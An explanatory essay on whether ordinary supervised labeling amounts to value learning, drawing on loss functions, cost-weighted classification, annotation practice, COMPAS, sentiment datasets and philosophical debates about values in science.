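# Is ordinary supervised labeling already a form of value learning?

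## What are supervised labeling and value learning, and how could one be the other?

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that already have answers attached. The answers, called labels, often come from people, who might label a photograph "cat" or a website comment "offensive". Value learning is a newer and much less settled idea from research on the safety of advanced AI. A value learner would work out from data what people care about and then act on what it learned. Many labels record judgments that depend on what the labeler cares about, which raises the question of whether labeling is already a form of value learning.

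### Training on labels

The *Supervised Learning* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a learner that receives examples, each with input features (such as the words of a review) and a target feature (such as whether the review is favorable). The learner then has to predict the target for new examples from their inputs alone.

An annotator (a person who labels data, usually for pay and under written instructions) reads ten reviews of an electric kettle and marks each one "positive" or "negative". A simple classifier, which is a model that sorts things into categories, can learn from these ten labels. It keeps a number for every word, adds up the numbers for the words in a review, and converts the sum into a probability that the label is "positive". Every number starts at zero, so each review starts with a probability of 0.5. Training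 repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to bring the probabilities closer to the annotator's labels, so the number for "quiet" rises and the number for "leaks" falls.

The loss function measures how close the model's predictions are to the recorded labels. It assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. A common choice is −ln(p) for each review, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. At the start that comes to 0.69 per review, or 6.93 for all ten. Suppose that after training the model gives 0.9 to the recorded label on nine reviews but only 0.2 on the tenth. The total is then about 2.56, of which 1.61 comes from the tenth review.

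The tenth review reads "Boils fast, wakes the whole house", and the annotator marked it "positive". Another annotator might well have marked it "negative", and then the same prediction about the same kettle would have added only 0.22 to the loss. Practitioners call the recorded label the ground truth, meaning the label treated as correct in training and testing, however anyone arrived at it. The *ground truth* entry in the glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms* lists human labeling, sensor data and simulation as possible origins.

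### Learning what to value

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that very intelligent agents that maximize a reward signal would often act in ways that conflict with people's goals, and proposed value learners as an alternative. A value learner starts out without knowing its utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. The agent learns the function from the evidence and chooses actions to maximize it.

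A large set of labels could serve as evidence about what people value, but only once somebody has specified what a label implies about the value of an outcome. In ordinary supervised learning nobody does this, so the label "cat" is evidence about a picture rather than about what people value.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) models value learning on supervised learning. Writing a rule by hand that identifies cats in a video stream is nearly impossible, but people can train a system to do it, and perhaps a system could learn values the same way. However, an image classifier sorts images, while a system that learned values from labels would have to sort outcomes, the states of the world that its actions might bring about. Soares leaves open what a dataset of labeled outcomes would look like.

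The system in this sketch also has more parts than a classifier. It builds a causal model of the world, uses the model to predict where each available action would lead, rates the predicted outcomes, and carries out the action with the best-rated result. Labeled data change only the ratings. The kettle classifier has something like the ratings but none of the other parts. It takes in a review that someone has already written and only returns a probability. Soares describes several ways learning the ratings could go wrong, for instance when the training data leave out something people care about, but this difference would remain even if the ratings were perfect.

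For Soares, builders must also design a system to pursue human intentions, because understanding them is not enough. Humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex to serve reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. A machine could likewise know what its makers want and do something else. A value learner in this sense must both infer from data what people value and act on what it infers.

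### Preferences and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. A value is a standard by which a person judges things good or bad, and one value can explain many preferences. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, in which values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge.

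The first labeled table in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates the gap between predicting a person's choices and learning what they value. Its caption calls the rows examples of a user's preferences. They record whether one person read or skipped each of eighteen articles on a discussion site, along with the article's length, whether the person knew the author, whether it opened a new thread, and whether the person was at home or at work. In all eighteen rows, the person skips long articles and short follow-ups by unknown authors, and reads the rest. A learner that found this rule might predict the next click very well, but the rule doesn't show whether the person is pressed for time or hates padding. On holiday, someone who had skipped long articles for lack of time might read them, while someone who hates padding would still skip them.

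Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions, rarely addresses this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on aligning AI with human values against a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences were used as a proxy for values in 82%, while 9% based values on principles, meaning abstract ideals or standards such as truth or human rights. Utility maximization was explicitly or implicitly part of the technical method in 87%, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

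The way the sample was selected tilts it toward preferences. Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. One of the four has "human preferences" in its title, and another is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. Papers that cite this work will tend to use its methods, so the 82% is better read as a figure for one large research tradition than for all writing about machines and values.

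The scoring was itself a difficult labeling task. Two co-authors read each paper. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but most answers were "no", and two readers who both say "no" a lot will often agree by chance. A standard measure that corrects for this, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, came to 0.22. Agreement on preferences versus principles was better, at 86% and 0.47. The percentages from this scoring are imprecise, but it would take a lot of misreading to overturn the general finding.

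The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also found that papers throughout the literature use "values," "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes RLHF for treating all feedback the same way, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

Equating the two can be a considered position. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the practice of defining values by preferences and traces it to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. These theories treat a person's ranking of outcomes as all there is to know about what the person wants. If values are just preferences, a model that predicts people's rankings in every situation has learned their values. But if values are standards that explain preferences, a model can match every recorded choice and still have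 the wrong standard, as with the reader of short articles. The second view fits better with how people argue about right and wrong, because they give reasons for their rankings and sometimes revise the rankings in response. Even on the first view, "offensive" is not a ranking of outcomes, and someone would still have to say what the label implies about how outcomes rank.

### Three claims about labels

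The question of whether labeling is value learning runs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weak claim is that human values shape labels. To test it, researchers can give the same items and instructions to people with different values and check whether their labels differ accordingly. For some tasks, the claim is nearly uncontroversial. In *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022) start from the premise that detecting sexism, racism or toxicity rests on values that vary between cultures, so they write the intended values into the classifier's instructions. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) says that sentiment labels, like those on the kettle reviews, also depend on the annotator's situated judgment.

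The middle claim is that someone could recover those values from the labels. High accuracy on more examples of the same kind does not establish this, because a value and an incidental feature may occur together in all of them. The useful cases are those where only one of the two is present. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's value will recommend any doctor who explains well, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

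Their experiment has the same structure. They showed nine language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user in which one value always appeared with one superficial trait, such as avoiding harm with formal language. Then they swapped the pairings and asked which option the user would pick. On average the models followed the value in 30% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The models read the choices in a prompt and were not trained on them, and the value and the trait explained the choices equally well. The result is therefore evidence that these models lean towards the superficial trait when the data fit both explanations, but it does not show that richer data would fail to distinguish them.

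In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) tried to sort annotations into groups that share a value, on tasks that include toxic conversations and the safety of generated images. They used written reasons for the labels, an existing list of human values, or facts about the annotators such as age and ethnicity, which they treat as only a proxy for values. All of these add information to the label. Their use is a hint, though not proof, that the label alone contains too little information about values.

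The strong claim is that those values guide a system trained on the labels. Testing this requires a system that chooses between actions, preferably in cases where the value favors one action and some other consideration favors another. Liu and colleagues ran roughly this test. For each of 49 values, they trained language models on 4,000 pairs of AI answers in which one answer clearly served the value better, then gave the models scenarios in which two values called for different actions. Training on a value consistently moved the models' choices toward it, so some labels can steer a system that acts. But the researchers chose each value first and then selected pairs to match it, which is very different from training on whatever labels happen to exist.

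The weak claim can hold for a single label while the other two fail. Suppose four annotators read the comment "Only an idiot would believe that" and all mark it "offensive". One thinks it cruel to humiliate people. Another cares about good manners in public debate. A third shares the belief under attack and feels loyal to others who hold it. The fourth sees nothing wrong with the comment but values doing the job as told, and under the instructions, name-calling counts as offensive. Values shaped all four labels, and a fifth person who valued blunt speech above everything else might have answered "not offensive".

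All four annotators recorded the same label. Suppose they then see a polite comment arguing that people who hold the belief should not be allowed to teach. The annotator who objects to cruelty may well call it offensive, and the one who cares about manners may not. The first set of labels doesn't favor either answer, because a label doesn't record the values behind it. Thousands of labels from the same four people might narrow those values down, but whether they would in practice is an empirical question.

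To test the strong claim, suppose a classifier predicts "offensive" exactly as these annotators would. One website uses its scores to delete offensive comments. Another has noticed that offensive comments attract replies, so it uses the same scores to move them to the top of the page. The classifier is identical on both sites, but it serves the annotators' values on the first and works against them on the second. In each case a person decided how to use the scores, and the labels did not determine that choice. The case is less clear for reward models, which companies train on people's preferences between AI answers, because their scores shape how another model behaves.

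## Where do human values enter a labeled dataset and the training on it?

The two websites in the last example chose how to use a classifier's scores after training. Long before that, other people had decided what the classifier should predict, which labels annotators could pick from, what their instructions said, whom to hire, how to merge conflicting answers, and how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Annotators usually have little say in these decisions, even though their answers are the part of the process that looks most like human judgment.

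### The task and the categories

Whoever pays for a dataset usually decides what the model will predict, and that choice can carry a large judgment even when every label is accurate. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Judges across the United States consult it when they set bail or pass sentence. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so researchers who build or check such programs use records of new arrests instead. But an arrest depends both on what the defendant did and on whom the police watch and stop. Using arrests to stand for crimes is therefore a judgment, and the people who make it need not label anything themselves.

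Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* looks for the points where values entered the work of Yann LeCun and colleagues, who trained a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989. The obvious use for such a network was sorting mail, which people were doing for a living, so the decision to build it was not purely scientific. The digits came from zip codes on letters passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. In using them, LeCun and colleagues judged that Buffalo's mail was a good enough sample of handwriting, and they later reported errors on writing styles that the training data lacked. The digit labels were hardly controversial, and assigning them required no opinion on whether to build the network or whether the sample was good enough.

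The builder of the dataset also writes or borrows the list of categories. The builders of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, took theirs from a database of English words. The list limits what an annotator can express. If the only options are "offensive" and "not offensive", an annotator who finds a comment offensive but thinks the site should keep it can record only the first judgment. If the builder adds "offensive but worth keeping", the same annotator will give a different label, even though their values haven't changed.

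### Instructions, annotators and merged answers

The written instructions that tell annotators how to apply the categories usually come from the client, the company that ordered the labels. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. They concluded that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators shaped the labels much more than the annotators' own subjectivity, which earlier research had mostly blamed for biased labels. They also concluded that those involved largely accepted the imposed categories as a technical matter.

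An annotator's label can reflect the instructions more than the annotator's own values. Four people marked the comment "Only an idiot would believe that" as "offensive", one of them only because the instructions counted name-calling. If the client had instead counted insults only when they target an ethnic or religious group, all four might have marked it "not offensive" without any change in their values, including the person who thinks it cruel to humiliate anyone. A researcher who tried to infer the annotators' values from those labels would mostly recover the client's rule.

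Annotators also have reasons to follow rules they dislike. The Buenos Aires office employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods. Both companies practiced "impact sourcing", hiring people from poor and vulnerable groups to provide services at very competitive prices. A worker in that position has little to gain from disputing a client's definition.

Miceli and colleagues chose these companies partly because they had clear hierarchies, and they expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. The study is therefore good evidence that clients' judgments can end up in labels, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. The hierarchy is less visible on crowdsourcing platforms, where thousands of people take small jobs online. Fieldwork also can't show how many labels would have changed under different instructions. Measuring that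 would require giving similar annotators the same items with different instructions and comparing their labels.

No set of instructions covers every case, so annotators sometimes have to use their own judgment. The choice of annotators therefore matters somewhat. The client makes that choice directly or leaves it to an annotation company, and price is often a large factor. A client who asks annotators to identify comments that "a reasonable reader would find offensive" and sends the work to the cheapest bidder is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, whose idea of a reasonable reader the labels will reflect.

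After the annotators finish, the dataset's builder decides how to combine their answers into one label. Under a majority vote, an item that three of five annotators called "offensive" is labeled "offensive", and the other two answers are left out of the training data.

The finished label may therefore combine a client's rule, an annotator's reading of it, and a builder's way of settling disagreements. This supports the weak claim but makes the middle claim harder to establish, because recovering values from the labels also requires working out whose values they are.

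### What an error costs

Engineers choose the loss function, sometimes with advice from the people who will use the model. The kettle classifier's loss treated both kinds of error alike, which is fine for reviews but would often be a strange choice in medicine. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) use the example of pneumonia in *Misaligned by Design*. A false alarm inconveniences a patient, while a missed case may kill one, so they suppose for illustration that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

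This ratio determines when a hospital should act. Let p be the probability that a patient has pneumonia. The hospital can act, say by ordering more tests, or it can send the patient home. A false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 99, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the hospital acts, it pays 1 whenever there is no pneumonia, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it sends the patient home, the expected cost is 99p. Acting is cheaper when

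1 − p < 99p, which means p > 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. It is 50% only when both errors are equally bad.

Among 200 patients who each have a 3% chance of pneumonia, six are ill on average. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 99, acting on all 200 causes 194 units of harm, while sending everyone home causes 6 × 99 = 594. The hospital should therefore act, even though each patient is very probably healthy. If a miss were only three times as bad as a false alarm, sending everyone home would cause just 18 units of harm and would be the better policy, with the same X-rays and the same probabilities.

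The labels record only whether a patient had pneumonia, so the weight of 99 can't be derived from them. It has to come from doctors, patients, or whoever else has authority over the trade-off. An outsider who found the number in the program's code couldn't be sure why it was chosen. As Autor and colleagues point out, engineers also give extra weight to a class because it is rare, and in one well-known X-ray dataset only about 1% of the training images showed pneumonia. A weight of 99 could reflect a judgment about patients' lives or correct an imbalance in the data.

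With more than two categories, the penalties for errors form a table called a loss matrix, with a row for each true category and a column for each possible answer. A photo classifier with 1,000 categories has 999,000 possible confusions, too many for engineers to realistically set a penalty for each. The computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *Provably Beneficial AI* that they typically use a uniform matrix, which gives every confusion the same penalty. Under a uniform matrix, mistaking one breed of terrier for another is penalized as much as mistaking a person for a gorilla.

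Russell's example is a real photo classifier that labeled people as gorillas, which led to a costly public relations disaster. Comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult, and the engineers presumably knew that this mistake was worse than mixing up terriers, but their training procedure didn't use that knowledge. The case suggests that penalizing all errors equally is also a value judgment, because it treats them as equally harmful, which was badly wrong here. The philosopher Karaca, whose work Sterkenburg discusses, instead holds that social values enter a classifier mainly when engineers penalize some errors more than others, and that equal penalties simply serve accuracy.

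Russell proposes that the system treat the loss matrix as unknown. It would start with a probability distribution over possible matrices, label the images that are safe to label, answer "don't know" for others, and ask people for more information.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a gorilla and a 10% chance of showing a person, and that answering "don't know" has a loss of 0.5. Under a uniform loss matrix, where every error has a loss of 1, answering "gorilla" has an expected loss of 0.1, so the classifier gives that answer. Now suppose the classifier assigns equal probability to losses of 1 and 1,000 for calling a person a gorilla. The average is 500.5, which raises the expected loss of answering "gorilla" to about 50. Answering "person" has an expected loss of 0.9, so the classifier answers "don't know".

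A fixed matrix with 500.5 in that cell would have produced the same answer, since only the average matters for a single decision. The uncertainty becomes useful when the system can ask people which number is right, because their answer may improve many later decisions. This brings the classifier closer to Dewey's value learner, which also has to learn its utility function. However, the classifier would need people's views about how bad each confusion would be, which more photographs labeled "gorilla" would not supply. Russell only outlines the idea and reports no experiment. Someone would still have to choose the starting distribution and the people the system should ask.

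### Applying the costs before or after training

When engineers do know the costs, they can apply them at two points. They can multiply the penalty for errors on pneumonia cases by 99 during training, or they can train without weights and adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. Ordinary training pushes the model's answer toward the true probability, q. With weights of 99 to 1 and two classes, training pushes it toward

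99q / (99q + 1 − q).

If q is 1%, this is exactly 50%. A perfect model trained with the weights would therefore flag the same patients at a 50% cut-off as one trained without them would at a 1% cut-off.

Many engineers assume that a model will serve a purpose better if its training takes that purpose into account. Autor and colleagues tested this assumption by training neural networks on a public collection of chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. In each of the experiments below, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. They ran every version five times, because training involves chance. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, the quantity that weighted training is designed to reduce, and by classification utility, which counts correct final answers and gives those for the emphasized class 99 times the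 weight. The table shows averages over the five runs.

| Emphasized class | Weighted loss, weights used in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Classification utility, during training vs. afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 0.292 vs. 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 0.355 vs. 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.333 vs. 0.333 |
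| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.597 vs. 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 vs. 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 vs. 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training every time, and its worst run beat the best run of weighted training except on infiltration. For each run, Autor and colleagues report results from the point in training where the model did best on the test images. This makes both methods look better than they are, though probably to a similar degree, and for pneumonia the unweighted models did better throughout training.

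The effect on decisions was smaller. A more accurate probability changes a decision only when it moves a case across the cut-off. Utility rose by 5.82% for pneumonia but was unchanged to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration. The 27.3% improvement for cats was relative to a very small loss, and it barely affected the final answers.

Autor and colleagues attribute the result to the weights reducing how much a model gains from learning to tell some patients apart. Under the formula above, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get a weighted prediction of about 92%, and a patient with a 90% chance should get 99.9%. These predictions are so close that a model is penalized little for failing to distinguish the two patients, so training does less to teach it the difference. This mechanism is theoretical, since the experiments measure only the outcome. If unweighted training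 won simply because it is more efficient statistically, it should also have won without the adjustment afterwards, but it lost to weighted training. In these experiments, it worked better to account for how much worse one error is than another after training rather than during it.

When the label records a fact, prediction and value judgments can therefore stay separate. A model estimates how likely pneumonia is, and a hospital decides how bad each error would be. Another hospital with different priorities can use the same model with a different cut-off, without retraining it. The model never learned the value judgment behind the 99 to 1 ratio, and even perfect X-ray labels would not contain it.

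An automated process produced the labels in this X-ray collection, and some may be wrong, but each is a factual claim about a particular patient's lungs. Facts and values are harder to separate when labelers let their view of how bad each kind of error is affect their answers. For example, a radiologist might write "pneumonia" whenever the chance seems to exceed 10%, because she considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. A model trained on those labels predicts what she would write. If a hospital then applies its own 1% cut-off to the model's predictions, it counts the danger of a missed case twice, and it can't correct for this unless it knows about the radiologist's habit.

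It is unclear what would remain of a label such as "offensive" without the valuation. An unweighted model would estimate the probability that annotators object to a comment. A website could still choose its own cut-off for deleting comments, but that choice would rest on judgments that the annotators, or the client who instructed them, had already made. The experiments with X-rays, cats and maple trees do not bear on such labels.

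### Can a learning algorithm be free of values?

The argument behind the 1% threshold predates X-ray classifiers. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) observed that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, and that no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

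One objection is that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued for the probability view in 1956. On the usual reading of his argument, which Johnson sets out, having a degree of confidence in something isn't an act of accepting anything. Sterkenburg adds that Jeffrey saw great difficulties in this view too. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends a version of its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. These scientists have to communicate their results in some form, and Steele argues that in practice they can't do so without value judgments.

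Training a model without cost weights and applying the costs afterwards is close to what Jeffrey's side of the debate recommends. The model supplies the probabilities and somebody else makes the decision. Rudner's reply still has some force, because someone has to judge that the probabilities are good enough to use. Someone also has to choose among the ordinary loss functions. Under several of them, a model minimizes its expected penalty by giving the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. If a model gives a 1% probability to something that then happens, the penalty −ln(p) is 4.6, compared with 6.9 if it gives 0.1%. With squared error, (1 − p)², the penalties are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.998. A model that can't be right about everything may therefore make different mistakes under the two functions.

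Johnson argues that even an ideal engineer, free of commercial pressure and personal bias, could not build a value-free algorithm. Part of the case extends Rudner's argument to machine learning. A program that detects human shapes might be acceptable at 75% accuracy if it switches on office lights, but it has to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car. Johnson grants that a program that only assigned probabilities might escape this argument, but most programs also classify or act. COMPAS produces only a risk score, yet Johnson cites research suggesting that such scores influence judges' rulings.

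COMPAS also provides the clearest example of a choice that more data can't settle. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed more than 7,000 uses of the program and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that if a given risk score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in two groups (calibration), the groups can't also have equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of misses, except in trivial cases. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up. Johnson points out that people who want equal false alarm rates are making Rudner's argument, since they think that wrongly flagging Black defendants is a particularly serious mistake.

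Data alone never single out one conclusion, so scientists and engineers also rely on criteria such as simplicity. Johnson's other, more ambitious argument, which builds on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, is that these criteria don't serve only the search for truth, as defenders of value-free science say they do. An engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one has to justify the preference, probably by referring to what the model is for. Criteria that look neutral can also reflect the assumptions of the society in which they are used. When US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Research twenty years later found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should. In Johnson's view, the search for a simple theory had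 led researchers to treat the male body as the standard.

The Ambien case can also be read as an ordinary factual mistake that more attention to accuracy would have caught. Johnson could answer that whom researchers have in mind affects which differences they decide to check. That is plausible, but then the value enters through the choice of what to investigate rather than through simplicity itself.

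Sterkenburg, in a reply from December 2025, agrees that values other than truth inevitably enter the design of learning algorithms, but finds this second argument too hasty. LeCun's digit reader applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, because a pattern that is informative in one place is likely to be informative elsewhere. This design was based on a belief about images and was meant to make the reader accurate. There is also a mathematical case for the general rule of picking the candidate model with the fewest errors on the training data. If the set of candidates is limited enough, the training data are plentiful, and new cases come from the same source, the chosen model will provably, in any social setting, have a high probability of doing almost as well as the best candidate.

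Other choices in the digit reader had more to do with convenience. LeCun and colleagues used squared error because the training method needed a loss that changes smoothly as the model changes, and a count of mistakes does not. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as social and ethical values. The reply also sets aside the argument that began with Rudner, while acknowledging that philosophers generally consider it the strongest.

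Johnson and Sterkenburg therefore mostly agree about the loss function. Sterkenburg's distinction is still useful because, without it, "value-laden" could describe every design choice equally. Applying the same pattern detector across an image and counting a missed pneumonia as heavily as 99 false alarms are both design choices, but only the second expresses how much someone cares about an outcome.

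Even if Johnson is right about every design choice, the values belong mainly to engineers and their clients, who write them into the system. A value learner would have to infer from the data what people value, and neither side of this dispute gives a reason to think that training on labels does that.

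## Does a label such as "positive" or "offensive" state a fact or a preference?

A label of "pneumonia" on an X-ray is a claim about someone's lungs, and it is right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. Labels like "positive" and "offensive" are harder to classify as fact or preference. They concern approval and disapproval, but annotators often apply them to things the annotators themselves have no feelings about.

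### Whose attitude does "positive" record?

In the kettle example, an annotator marked the review "Boils fast, wakes the whole house" as positive. That label could record the writer's attitude toward the kettle, the annotator's guess at that attitude from six words, or the annotator's own feelings about noisy kettles. An annotator who sleeps lightly might recognize that the writer was pleased and still not want the kettle.

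Datasets differ in which of these they contain, although the label looks the same. In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) trained classifiers on film reviews without hiring any annotators. They collected reviews from an online newsgroup in which the reviewer had given the film stars or a numerical score, and a program turned the scores into labels. Without the neutral reviews, they had 1,301 positive and 752 negative ones by 144 people. They deleted the scores from the text, so the classifiers had to predict each verdict from the reviewer's words. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the best classifier was right 82.9% of the time.

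A star rating is about as close as sentiment data get to a recorded preference. Reviewers were reporting their own verdicts, and if one person rated two films differently, the ratings show which one that person preferred. The verdict can also differ sharply from what most of the review suggests. One reviewer in the collection, who hates the Spice Girls, wrote "But I loved it" about their film after calling it "a really awful movie" with a terrible mess of a plot.

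A classifier trained on these ratings learns which words go with high ratings, but not necessarily what the reviewers value in a film. Pang and colleagues noticed that a question mark was a useful sign of a negative review, because disappointed reviewers ask things like "What was the director thinking?" But the question mark isn't the reason the reviewer disliked the film. The classifier also pools all 144 reviewers, so someone who loves slow films and someone who loves car chases both supply examples of the same words of praise. To recover one reviewer's standards, a researcher would have to keep that person's ratings together and add information about the films. The collection has fewer than 20 positive and fewer than 20 negative reviews by any one person, which is little data for this purpose.

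Paid readers produce a different sort of label. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), Socher, Perelygin and colleagues started with 10,662 sentences from film reviews, half labeled positive and half negative according to the writer's overall opinion of the film. They broke the sentences into 215,154 phrases and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, to rate them on a slider from "very negative" to "very positive". Three people rated each phrase. The phrases appeared in random order, so a worker might have to rate "nerdy folks" without seeing the rest of the sentence.

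When readers rated whole sentences in this way, they rated many as neutral, even though the original labels had marked every one as for or against a film. The reviewer's verdict was about the film, and a single sentence often didn't convey it. A worker's rating of "nerdy folks" is mostly a judgment about how English speakers use those words. The worker doesn't need to have seen the film, and an opinion of it wouldn't help.

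In *Sentiment Analysis of Reviews*, Maks and Vossen (2013) compared the two kinds of label using 1,171 Dutch hotel reviews that came with the guests' own scores. Two readers rated each text by whether the guest would advise them to choose the hotel, and were told to ignore their own preferences as far as possible. Each reader agreed with the guests on about 90% of the reviews when ratings were sorted into positive and negative, but on only about 64% when there were four categories, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The readers agreed with each other more often, on 96% and 78% of the reviews respectively. One guest gave a hotel 7 out of 10 but wrote only that it seemed outdated and that the breakfast room couldn't cope with Sunday mornings, perhaps because the guest had enjoyed something the review didn't mention.

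Classifiers also predicted the readers' ratings more accurately. One standard method matched them about 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the guests' scores. Maks and Vossen conclude that developers should train on reader ratings, which is sensible for measuring the tone of a text. But neither reader had stayed at the hotel, so their agreement with each other is not evidence that they knew what the guest felt. A developer who picks the labels that are easiest to predict may therefore be moving away from the guest's preference.

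The gap can be much wider than it was for hotels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to upload 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each expressed. Six strangers then labeled each post. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrongly marked and missed emotions, strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged 0.32, and less similar strangers averaged 0.28. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 did somewhat better, at 0.40. The test was hard, since labelers could choose any number of the 28 options, and some writers were labeling posts that were months old. Even so, a dataset of strangers' "sadness" labels seems to be a poor record of which writers were sad.

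An annotator's own likes and dislikes can also affect the label, usually because the question was vague. Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, gives the example "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1". An annotator who has to call this positive or negative may think of the result, which is good news only for one side. Mohammad instead asks what kind of language the speaker is using, and tells annotators to ignore whether they agree with the speaker. "Evolution makes no sense" is then negative, whatever the annotator believes. The instructions also ask for the answer that most people would give, which further separates the label from the annotator's own opinion.

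A star rating records the preference of the person who gave it, while a paid reader's label is normally an estimate of somebody else's attitude or of the tone of a text. The label reflects the reader's own preference only by accident or because the reader was asked for it. A model trained on either kind can become good at telling whether people are pleased. The training does not make the model favor outcomes that please people, although a developer could later use its scores as a reward for a system that writes text.

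### Words that describe and evaluate

A person who calls a comment "offensive", "toxic", "hateful" or "rude" is normally expressing disapproval of it, whereas an annotator who marks a film review "positive" is reporting the reviewer's approval. These words also describe the comment, since a comment can be bad in many ways without being rude. Philosophers call words that both evaluate and describe "thick", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams in 1985. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin in comparison, because they express an evaluation with little description.

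Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offense by indicating a lack of respect can't consistently deny that it is rude. If she is right, facts alone are enough to establish an evaluation, and "rude" could be a factual label even though it expresses disapproval.

A common reply, based on one by R. M. Hare, applies the same argument to "lewd", a word that many people object to. If Foot is right, anyone who accepts that something is an overt sexual display must also accept that it is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. But plenty of people see nothing wrong with overt sexual displays. They might grant that a dance is "lewd", in scare quotes, and still refuse to condemn it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this reply isn't conclusive, because refusing to use a word doesn't make it false. Dried plums are still prunes, even if someone won't call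 them that.

Annotators can take either side of this argument, and for a dataset that matters more than which side is right. Suppose three annotators look at a photograph of a dancer and agree on what it shows. The first disapproves and marks it "lewd". The second doesn't mind it but also marks it "lewd", because that is how people use the word. The third rejects the sexual morality behind the word and marks it "not lewd". The first two gave the same label although only the first disapproves, and the third gave a different label from the second although neither sees anything wrong with the photograph.

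The philosopher John McDowell argued that someone who doesn't understand the evaluative point of a thick concept, such as rudeness, could not work out which new cases its users would include, because those cases need not have anything in common apart from that point. Testing this with a classifier trained on labels of "rude" would require cases where the usual signs of rudeness are missing, such as an elaborately polite letter meant to humiliate. Good results on new comments from the same website wouldn't be enough, because the classifier might be relying on insults and capital letters.

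McDowell's argument also requires only that a person understand the values behind a word. An anthropologist can learn what counts as blasphemous in a religion without believing in it. If a model learned to apply "rude" as people do, even in strange cases, that would support the middle claim, that the values can be recovered from labels. The strong claim would still need evidence that the model avoids being rude or acts on its judgments of rudeness in some other way.

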